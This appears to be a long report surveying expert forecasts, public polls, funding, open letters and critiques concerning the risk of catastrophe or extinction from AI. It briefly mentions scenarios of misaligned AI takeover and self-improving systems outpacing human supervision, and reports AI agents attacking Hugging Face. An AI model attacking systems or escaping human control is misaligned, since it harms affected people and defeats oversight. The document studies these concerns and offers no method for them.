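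His chance that a takeover kills more than a tenth of humanity must lie in between. If p is the probability of that many deaths given a takeover, the average share killed is at most p × 100 percent + (1 − p) × 10 percent. For the average to reach 50 percent, p must be at least 0.44, so the overall chance is between about 16 and 35 percent. He could thus report 9 percent, 35 percent or something in between without changing his beliefs.

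Another difference is that the summit's question covered every cause, while LEAP's figure in the table covers only AI. When the institute asked the experts about a catastrophe from any cause, their median for 2100 rose from 5 to 10 percent. That is closer to the summit's figure, though the two groups were still answering about different events. LEAP forecasters also disagreed about how separate the causes are. Some thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others counted nuclear war or pandemics as largely separate risks.

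Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists in AI risk how likely 24 kinds of danger were to cause a catastrophe by 2030. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. On current trends, the specialists gave 18 of the 24 dangers a chance above 10 percent, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems acquiring dangerous capabilities, according to Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?*

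That is much higher than LEAP's 0.3 percent by 2030, but LEAP's figure is for the death of a tenth of humanity, about 820 million people, which is 820 times the MIT study's threshold for deaths. LEAP's smaller disaster is a better comparison because it has the same financial threshold as the MIT study. Experts gave it a 62 percent chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen by then, a one in four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16 percent by 2031, not far from the MIT figures. The MIT team also warns against adding up its 24 probabilities, because the categories overlap and a single cyberattack could count under several.

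Measuring how much groups disagree requires asking them the same question. LEAP did this, and its experts' figure for the larger catastrophe was about twice the superforecasters'. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a far wider gap. The concerned experts gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent, a ratio of more than 160. But the organisers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so this gap can't be generalised to all experts and forecasters.

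Not all skilled forecasters give low numbers. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a well-known forecasting group, together put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, provided no other catastrophe came first. Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months by more than AI experts did, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). If they also expect too little progress in the coming decades, their 2.4 percent estimate is probably too low, since both optimists and pessimists among the LEAP forecasters agreed that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

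## How worried is the general public?

About two thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast. In polls from the past year, the share who fear for human survival ranged from 27 to 73 percent, depending on the question. Very few voters count AI among the most important issues, and most of those who do seem to be thinking of something other than extinction.

### The polls of autumn 2026

From 24 to 28 September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked American adults about the pace of AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64 percent said it was "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which sounds like the specialists' main worry,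 and about as many wanted the government to protect the country's workers. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press said his chief concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up the film *Terminator* and said he could do nothing about where AI was going.

Other pollsters asked directly about human survival in the same few weeks. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults a different question for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. In October, ABC News,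 the *Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos asked people to rate several possible dangers, and one third saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Two earlier polls asked how likely such an outcome was. The blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) says that 53 percent of the adults YouGov surveyed for Yahoo News in October 2025 thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll for the magazine *The Argument* in which only 27 percent of registered voters called extinction likely.

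| Pollster and date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults, half of them for some questions | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 37% almost certain or significant, 63% with "moderate" |
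| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Quinnipiac's figure is the highest, probably because a question about concern mixes how likely people think an event is with how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can truthfully say she is concerned about it. A person who answers "moderate risk" may have 2 percent in mind, or 40. None of these pollsters asked for a percentage, so their results can't be turned into a p(doom) for the public. Even the two that asked about likelihood got figures that differ by a factor of two, which suggests that many people have no settled view.

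### Agreeing when asked, and caring unprompted

*The Argument* also asked voters to name their two most important issues, and only 6 percent included AI. Jain reports that 25 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues. That is more than nine in ten of the 27 percent who thought extinction likely. Only about 2 percent of voters both thought extinction likely and prioritized AI, so the other 4 percent who prioritized it must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

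Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives, and he expects opinion to move quickly if a crisis comes. The answers may also be more reasonable than they look. A voter who expects extinction in two hundred years, or who believes that nothing she votes for will prevent it, might sensibly worry more about her rent. Some voters, perhaps like some AI researchers, had probably formed no opinion before they were asked.

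People's behaviour suggests the same lack of urgency. SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people marched past AI company offices in London in February 2026. The campaign group PauseAI called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety.

We can learn little from exit polls of the November 2026 midterm elections about how much voters worry about AI. In CNN's early results, reported in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), 39 percent of voters gave the economy as their top concern, 32 percent democracy, 14 percent immigration, 8 percent health care, 4 percent foreign policy and 3 percent crime. These add up to 100, so AI was evidently not among the answers on offer. CBS News (2026) also had voters choose their most important issue from a list. Gallup likewise wrote the list of 16 national problems it asked Americans about in March 2026, so the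 absence of AI from that list can't show whether people would volunteer it as a worry, though SmarterArticles treats it as a sign that they don't.

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans to rate AI's risks to society, and 57 percent rated them high or very high. Pew then asked these people to give their main reason in their own words. *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that 27 percent of them said AI would erode human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Another 18 percent mentioned misinformation, and 17 percent doubted that people could control AI. That last group is just under 10 percent of all adults (0.57 × 17), and perhaps only a few of them were thinking of extinction. One man in the group worried that society would be too slow to regulate the technology.

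Extinction also ranks low when pollsters supply the list of dangers. In the October poll for ABC News, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54 percent that it would increase inequality. Extinction was the lowest of the five, at 33 percent. In May, a CBS News (2026) survey of 2,064 adults had already found that 65 percent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, while 18 percent thought it would increase it.

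More people see nuclear war than AI as a likely cause of human extinction. When YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes, 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic.

Americans are also more afraid of what people will do with AI than of what AI will do by itself. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same ranking in a survey taken that month, although most respondents feared both.

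### Party, age and country

Fear of AI has become much more partisan since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity, compared with 61 and 44 percent by September 2026. Trust in AI has also shifted along party lines. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. President Trump's support for rapid development and his dismissal of the warnings as a hoax are a likely reason, though neither survey tested this.

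The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question. In the Associated Press poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). In the ABC News poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The Blaze stresses how closely the two sides agreed in Politico's poll, where 17 percent of each thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But when people who saw a significant or moderate risk are included, the total is 72 percent on the left and 61 percent on the right. The gap was slightly wider on pausing AI development, which 58 percent of the left and 44 percent of the right favoured. The parties are closer on regulation in general, as Rutgers found that 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans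 wanted strict regulation.

Young adults now tend to be more negative about AI than older people. Seventy percent of people under 30 told the Associated Press that development was too fast, compared with 60 percent of those aged 60 and over. But in an earlier poll of registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, people over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. The questions were not identical, but young people do seem to have changed their minds. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults, who became more sceptical about AI's overall impact, the way businesses use it and its effect on jobs.

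Lack of experience with AI doesn't explain young adults' pessimism about it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey from June and July 2026 in which 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. Yet adults under 30 were more likely than those over 65 both to use AI heavily and to expect a negative impact (47 percent to 30 percent). Worry about jobs may outweigh the usual link between using AI and liking it, since 69 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for employment.

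People outside America also worry about extinction. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, 55 to 65 percent in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 22 to 33 percent thought the risk very low or nonexistent. In each country, 45 to 51 percent wanted to pause the development of more powerful systems, and 31 to 40 percent wanted to continue it.

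Americans stood out mainly because more of them said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In the United States 17 percent said so, compared with an average of 12 percent across all six countries, which implies an average of about 11 percent in the other five. Politico also found that supporters of different parties were less divided in Europe and Canada than in the United States. All six countries are rich Western democracies, so these results are not evidence of opinion in China or India.

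### Did the events of summer 2026 change opinion?

In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September several people at leading AI companies warned publicly that AI might kill everyone. SmarterArticles concludes that the September warnings raised public fear. It cites the 63 percent in Politico's poll and the earlier 53 percent in Yahoo's, but the two polls asked different questions. To show that opinion moved, a pollster would need to have asked the same question before and after the warnings.

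Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked Americans whether AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives. In March 2026, 55 percent said it would do more harm, 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53 percent, so the large rise came before the summer, and the summer's events did not add to it. Rutgers likewise found overall confidence in AI at 46 percent in August 2026, almost the same as in late 2024, because changes among Democrats and Republicans cancelled each other out.

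People who expected AI to spoil education or take their jobs had no particular reason to change their answer after a cyberattack. An effect is most likely to show up in answers to a question YouGov has asked since 2023, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, YouGov found that 46 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43 percent that November (YouGov 2023) and 36 percent by the end of 2024 (MarketingProfs), then began to rise again during 2025 (YouGov 2025). So the increase among liberals by September 2026 may have started well before the attack on Hugging Face.

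YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed that month's warnings. YouGov repeats many of its questions, so these reports are probably the best evidence that the attack and the warnings had some effect on public opinion. They can't separate the effect of the attack from that of the warnings, which came two months later and got far more attention.

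In February 2026, 63 percent of adults already thought AI was moving too fast, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, 71 percent did in YouGov's poll for *The Economist*, as Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports. The drop from 71 percent to the Associated Press's 64 percent doesn't mean that people became calmer, because the Associated Press worded its question differently from these pollsters.

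Opinion about AI can change quickly when it concerns something people can see. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, in the spring of 2026 and between 16 June and 19 July. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share expecting AI to harm the country was 42 percent in the spring and 39 percent in the summer, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

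### Does the public now share the specialists' view?

Much of the public agrees with the specialists who want to slow AI development. Quinnipiac found that 30 percent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down, for a total of 77 percent. But only 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction in the ABC News poll two weeks later. If the two samples represent the same population, at least 77 − 33 = 44 percent of Americans want to stop or slow AI without seeing a high risk that it will wipe out humanity.

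The public's estimates are also far more spread out. At the 2026 summit of leaders in the existential-risk field, every respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment this century. In each of the six countries Politico surveyed, a fifth to a third of people saw a very low risk or none, while one American in six thought destruction almost certain. Members of the public do give percentages in LEAP, and they gave a much smaller AI disaster a lower chance than the experts did.

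Fear of misuse doesn't separate the public from specialists as clearly as it seems to, because specialists worry about it too. Most people at the summit wanted more effort on preventing anyone from using AI to seize power. But specialists have a dictatorship or an engineered pandemic in mind, while a member of the public may be thinking of a scammer who uses a cloned voice to ask her mother for money.

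The American public is more pessimistic about AI than the people who build and study it, largely for reasons that have little to do with extinction. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, Pew put the same questions to 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, but only 17 percent of the public did. Sixty-four percent of the public expected fewer jobs, compared with 39 percent of the experts. The experts were AI professionals of all kinds, and few were safety specialists.

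The public also does not seem to have adopted the specialists' view simply because it trusts them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, some of whom had issued the September warnings. According to SmarterArticles, only about half of the people in Politico's poll thought the AI leaders who gave such warnings really believed them.

These differences matter for policy. Jain reports that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the widespread problems they fear. Such measures might satisfy many of the people who now want AI to slow down, but they would not help control a superintelligent system.

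## In which groups is concern concentrated?

Specialists who worry about existential risk from AI are more concentrated than worried members of the public. Many work around San Francisco Bay or in London, and many came to the field through effective altruism or the rationalist community. A few rich donors fund much of the independent research. Critics therefore see a movement with wealthy patrons. But more than a thousand employees of AI companies have signed a warning, and so have eminent scientists who came to the subject late and from outside these communities.

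### Where the specialists work

Judging roughly by head offices, much of the technical field is in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Anthropic, OpenAI, METR, Goodfire, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Alignment Research Center are all in the Bay Area, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives them 129 technical FTEs between them. Britain's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind add 80 in London. MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which train or host researchers in one place or the other, add another 48. The total is 257 of the 604 technical FTEs, or 43 percent, not counting smaller groups in both places. With Glass.ai's higher figures for the AI companies, it would be 545 of 892, or 61 percent.

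Both percentages are based on the assumption that everyone works at head office, which is certainly wrong for a company as large as Google DeepMind. Even so, probably about half or more of the technical field lives in these two areas. Policy specialists are probably more scattered, because people who want to influence American law usually have to spend time in Washington, EU rules are made in Brussels, and some government posts are open only to citizens or people with a security clearance.

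Much less is known about China. Chinese authors contributed to roughly 6,900 AI safety articles between 2019 and 2024, judging by the Emerging Technology Observatory's figures. That is a large research effort, but the Observatory defines safety broadly, so the count doesn't show how many of the researchers fear a catastrophe. Some prominent Chinese scientists clearly take the danger seriously. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and several colleagues met Western researchers in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Four of the first 50 signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement are also at Beijing institutions, two of them at Tsinghua University. These examples don't show how many Chinese researchers are worried, but they are evidence that concern isn't confined to California and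 London.

### Who pays for the work

Two technology fortunes fund much of the independent research. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly distributes money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It is almost certainly the largest charitable funder of AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies largely on money from Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the fund recommended grants to 89 organisations in 2025, and AI received $34 million, or 86 percent of the money.

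Coefficient Giving's exact share of charitable funding is harder to establish. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main funders and their budgets, but its figures are often best guesses from public information. It also counts some money twice, such as Coefficient Giving's funding for BlueDot, a training organisation with its own row in the tables. But only a few dozen people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety, and many are fairly junior. A researcher whose idea doesn't appeal to them has few other charities to ask for money.

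She could look for a job at a company or in government instead. The AI Security Institute and the three AI companies on McAleese's list account for 135 of his 604 technical FTEs, or 22 percent. If Glass.ai's company figures are more accurate, the proportion is 423 of 892, or 47 percent. The donors are therefore very powerful among independent groups but much less so in the technical field as a whole.

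The balance could soon shift again. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt to record every safety organisation's headcount and spending in the spring of 2026, just before what its author calls an "incoming flood of 2026 funding". New donors could make the field less dependent on two fortunes, but they could also ask the same few dozen grantmakers where to send their money.

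### The movements and how they recruit

Effective altruists and rationalists no longer make up the whole AI safety field, and it is uncertain how many safety workers belong to either movement today. In a 2020 survey of effective altruists by the research group Rethink Priorities, 71 percent of respondents were men, 76 percent were white and 82 percent were under 35. These figures are old, and they cover effective altruists of every kind, including people who work on malaria or farm animals. AI Impacts found an even larger majority of men among AI researchers, so the imbalance is not unique to effective altruism.

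The best-known sociological account of the field is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. It describes an "epistemic community", a network of people who share moral convictions and standards for what counts as knowledge. It examines the community's web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions, which all support one another. A student might read about the danger on a forum, apply for a fellowship at a careers adviser's suggestion, post her results on the same forum and win a prize there. If she then takes a job at an AI company or a think tank, her colleagues hear the forum's ideas from her as expert opinion. Ahmed and her colleagues think that outsiders need to understand this culture to judge the community's claims about AI properly, because its members move into industry, universities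 and government.

Hiring practices in 2026 fit this description well. Safety organisations recruit accountants and lawyers from anywhere, but for jobs such as running a training programme they usually want someone who already knows the community. Applicants take fellowships partly to show that they share an employer's mission. Those fellowships mostly select for research ability, so people with more general skills seem most likely to get hired through personal connections.

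A young field might work like this for innocent reasons, since an organisation with six employees can't spend a year teaching the subject to new staff, including office staff. The account also fits some parts of the field better than others, because Ahmed and her colleagues chose to study the forums and prizes where the community is most visible. A security engineer who joined an AI company from a bank, for example, may never have read those forums.

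### The statement of 2023

The open letters show how far worry has spread beyond this network. In a one-sentence statement in May 2023, the Center for AI Safety said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including more than 100 professors of AI. The center's staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

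Of the first 50 people on the list, 20 worked at companies that develop AI, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The other 30 included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most-cited computer scientists, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Some came from other fields. Martin Hellman helped invent modern cryptography, Alan Robock studies the climate effects of nuclear war, and Angela Kane was the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Kane's signature is weak evidence about how neural networks behave, but it shows that the sentence made sense to someone who had spent years on another catastrophic risk.

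Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with signatories Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* noted that his employer, Meta, was also missing, as was the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had just asked the US Senate for more regulation. LeCun considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown, and TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI".

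### "Pacing the Frontier"

A second letter, published on 28 July 2026, was open only to employees of leading AI companies. Its signatories said there was a "real risk" that AI that automates AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing such progress in case that becomes necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

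*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that evening, has 1,134 names, including 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total was more than 1,200 the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Meta had been missing in 2023. Staff of xAI were absent this time, although two of its co-founders had signed the earlier statement.

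To estimate what share of the companies' employees signed the open letter, the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures by the number of staff on LinkedIn. The blogger Zvi reports the estimate in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

| Company | Signatories, 28 July 2026 | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
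| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The staff numbers are the least reliable part of these estimates. Earlier in the year, Glass.ai counted only a little over 11,000 people at these companies and xAI combined. The companies were hiring quickly, but hardly fast enough to double their staff in a few months, so LinkedIn and Glass.ai must have counted different people. With 11,000 as the total, the three companies' signatories would be about 10 percent of staff. Google's figure of 10,219 also seems to cover only DeepMind, while the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. Google as a whole employs well over 100,000 people, so its 199 signatories are less than 0.2 percent of its staff.

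A reasonable estimate is therefore that 4 to 10 percent of staff at the three companies together signed, if Google means only DeepMind. The share was almost certainly higher among senior researchers. Zvi observes that far more than 4 percent of the biggest names signed.

The signatories included people outside the safety teams. Glass.ai had found 119 safety workers at Anthropic, so even if all of them signed, 427 of the company's 546 signatories did other work. Anthropic says 119 is much too low, and the company has grown since, but job titles also show that people outside safety signed. They include a recruiter, people who sell Anthropic's products to businesses and governments, and OpenAI staff who make models more capable by working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous quantities of text.

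### Why signatures aren't a survey

Survey teams choose whom to ask and record disagreement, while an open letter records only the people who agree and sign. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many people in a group share a concern. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees sign a letter, they may be the only ones who agree with it. Or 800 may agree, but 700 of them didn't sign because they were on holiday, feared for their careers or don't sign letters.

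Pressure could also have encouraged or discouraged signing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and an ambitious employee might have wanted her name to appear near her chief executive's. But 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, which suggests that some saw a risk in signing.

The letter doesn't mention extinction, which makes the list of signatories even harder to use as a measure of concern about it. Zvi, who strongly supports the letter, thinks the wording was deliberately and wisely vague, because people could sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. The signatories' comments do show different views. One OpenAI employee wrote of a "deadly race" in which people must coordinate to survive, while another said he was not in favour of stopping and hoped for a galaxy full of artificial superintelligences. Nate Soares of the Machine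 Intelligence Research Institute complained that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security breaches, although many signatories had the end of humanity in mind. The phrase does hide that difference, which may also be why so many people signed.

The letter shows that more than 1,000 employees, most of them willing to be named, want governments to be able to slow down their own industry, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree.

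### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so his work was building AI systems rather than safety research. In posts that drew more than 125 million views, he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

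Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He told *WIRED* that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He feared a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

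Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about what its staff believe. He admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. More staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then spoke up, and within two days Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) had collected warnings from nine experts.

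Coxon had worked beside the people he described, so his report deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But "the people building AI" covers thousands of employees, and he can only have heard the private fears of a few, probably those most inclined to talk about them. Hubinger's "we" has the same limitation. Coxon also made clear that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, though he expected that it would as the pressure grew.

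### The Palisade interviews

Later that month Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published video interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high". Employees complained that their companies celebrated people who build new models more than those who urge caution, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

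Nanda says he would leave his job if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, the only interviewee who had worked at Anthropic, left because he thought AI needed real government oversight, and he has since led Palisade itself.

Palisade says that its sample isn't representative. According to SMARTmania, Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. The videos help explain how worried insiders reason and why some of them stay, but they can't be used to estimate how common such people are. The coin-toss estimate comes from one man.

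### Is it an ideology?

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attribute nearly all of this to one movement. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) takes its acronym from seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to a humanity transformed by technology and, often, spread through space. Longtermism holds that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace all seven to twentieth-century eugenics, which also aimed to improve the human stock.

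Gebru and Torres argue that people with these beliefs founded and financed both the companies racing to build artificial general intelligence and the organisations that warn about it. On this account, the same beliefs motivate the race and the warnings, and billionaires fund both. Gebru and Torres also say that the companies use other people's data and poorly paid labour, and that the harm falls on groups that had no say. They argue that engineers should build systems for specific tasks, because a system meant to do everything has no defined purpose to test it against.

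Torres developed the historical part in September 2026. When early transhumanists realised that powerful new technologies might destroy the world, they could have supported a ban, as the computer scientist Bill Joy did in 2000. According to Torres, they rejected a ban because it would also have ruled out their utopia, and instead set out to make superintelligence safe. Torres argues that under Bostrom's original definition, never developing such technologies would itself be an existential catastrophe. Torres also believes that members of the movement coordinated the publicity for Coxon's resignation.

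Some of this history is hard to dispute. The donors exist, and the same money has gone to both sides of the supposed divide between the movement and AI companies. Tallinn, whose fortune pays for safety grants, also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. These ties are a reason to doubt that company-funded safety research is independent of the movement.

The theory is worse at explaining what parts of the movement now want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, now argues that superintelligence built with today's methods would go catastrophically wrong, and Yudkowsky and Soares have called for an international halt. If the movement's members cared above all about reaching a superintelligent utopia, the institute should be among the last to oppose building superintelligence. Torres limits the claim about the field's aims to safety "as traditionally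 conceived". Torres can also reply that Yudkowsky and Soares want to delay the utopia rather than give it up, though a delay with no fixed end is close to what Joy wanted.

Defenders also point to worried scientists who came from outside the movement. Hinton and Bengio had spent decades on neural networks, and they became publicly alarmed after seeing what language models could do. Bengio's later non-profit, LawZero, took money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, so he now has ties to the donors, but he had won his Turing Award long before. Barto's career was in reinforcement learning, and Hellman's in cryptography. Transhumanism is unlikely to explain why all of them are worried. But people usually learn arguments from others, and these scientists could have learned this one from transhumanists.

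The more basic reply is that the origin of a belief doesn't show it to be false. A preacher who thinks all pleasure is sinful may warn that drink ruins the liver. His motive is a good reason to check the claim, but the claim is true. Gebru and Torres have likewise given people a reason to look closely at the case for AI risk. To refute it, they would have to show that one of its steps fails, for instance by demonstrating that training can reliably give very capable systems the goals their designers want. Their engineering argument instead supports the case for risk, since nobody can show that a system is safe if nobody can test it adequately.

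### Is it advertising?

A more cynical explanation is that AI companies warn of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. This suspicion dates back at least to the 2023 statement, when the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Investors may also pay more for a share in something that could transform the world, and some sceptics point out that regulation aimed at preventing extinction could favour large firms over small competitors.

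The charge is strongest against executives and official endorsements. When Anthropic supports a letter about slowing the whole industry, it improves its reputation for caution without having to slow down alone. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another, and he told Reuters that anyone doing something very dangerous "should just slow down". Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in the month their chief executives called for a slower pace, though OpenAI also held back a more powerful one.

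The theory does not fit employees well. Coxon told the news site Axios that Anthropic staff must stay six months before they receive any of their shares, and that he left after four. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he would therefore gain nothing from a higher valuation of Anthropic, although this leaves open whether he owns shares from his time at OpenAI. He did gain an enormous audience, but he accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, which would be an odd way to advertise it. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for superintelligence would also be poor advertising.

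In the Palisade videos, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers that they should absolutely distrust what she says because the lab pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Her advice is sensible, but it applies equally to employees who call the danger small, because someone whose salary and shares depend on building more powerful AI has at least as much reason to play the risk down. Coxon claims that senior people do this, and that they speak more mildly to journalists than in private.

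The timing also weakens the theory that warnings about AI risk are advertising. Yudkowsky's institute turned to the risks in 2005, when it had no product to advertise, and OpenAI and DeepMind formed their first safety teams years before ChatGPT. Meta might also have profited from the fear, since it was developing and promoting its own language models, but it did not join the 2023 statement.

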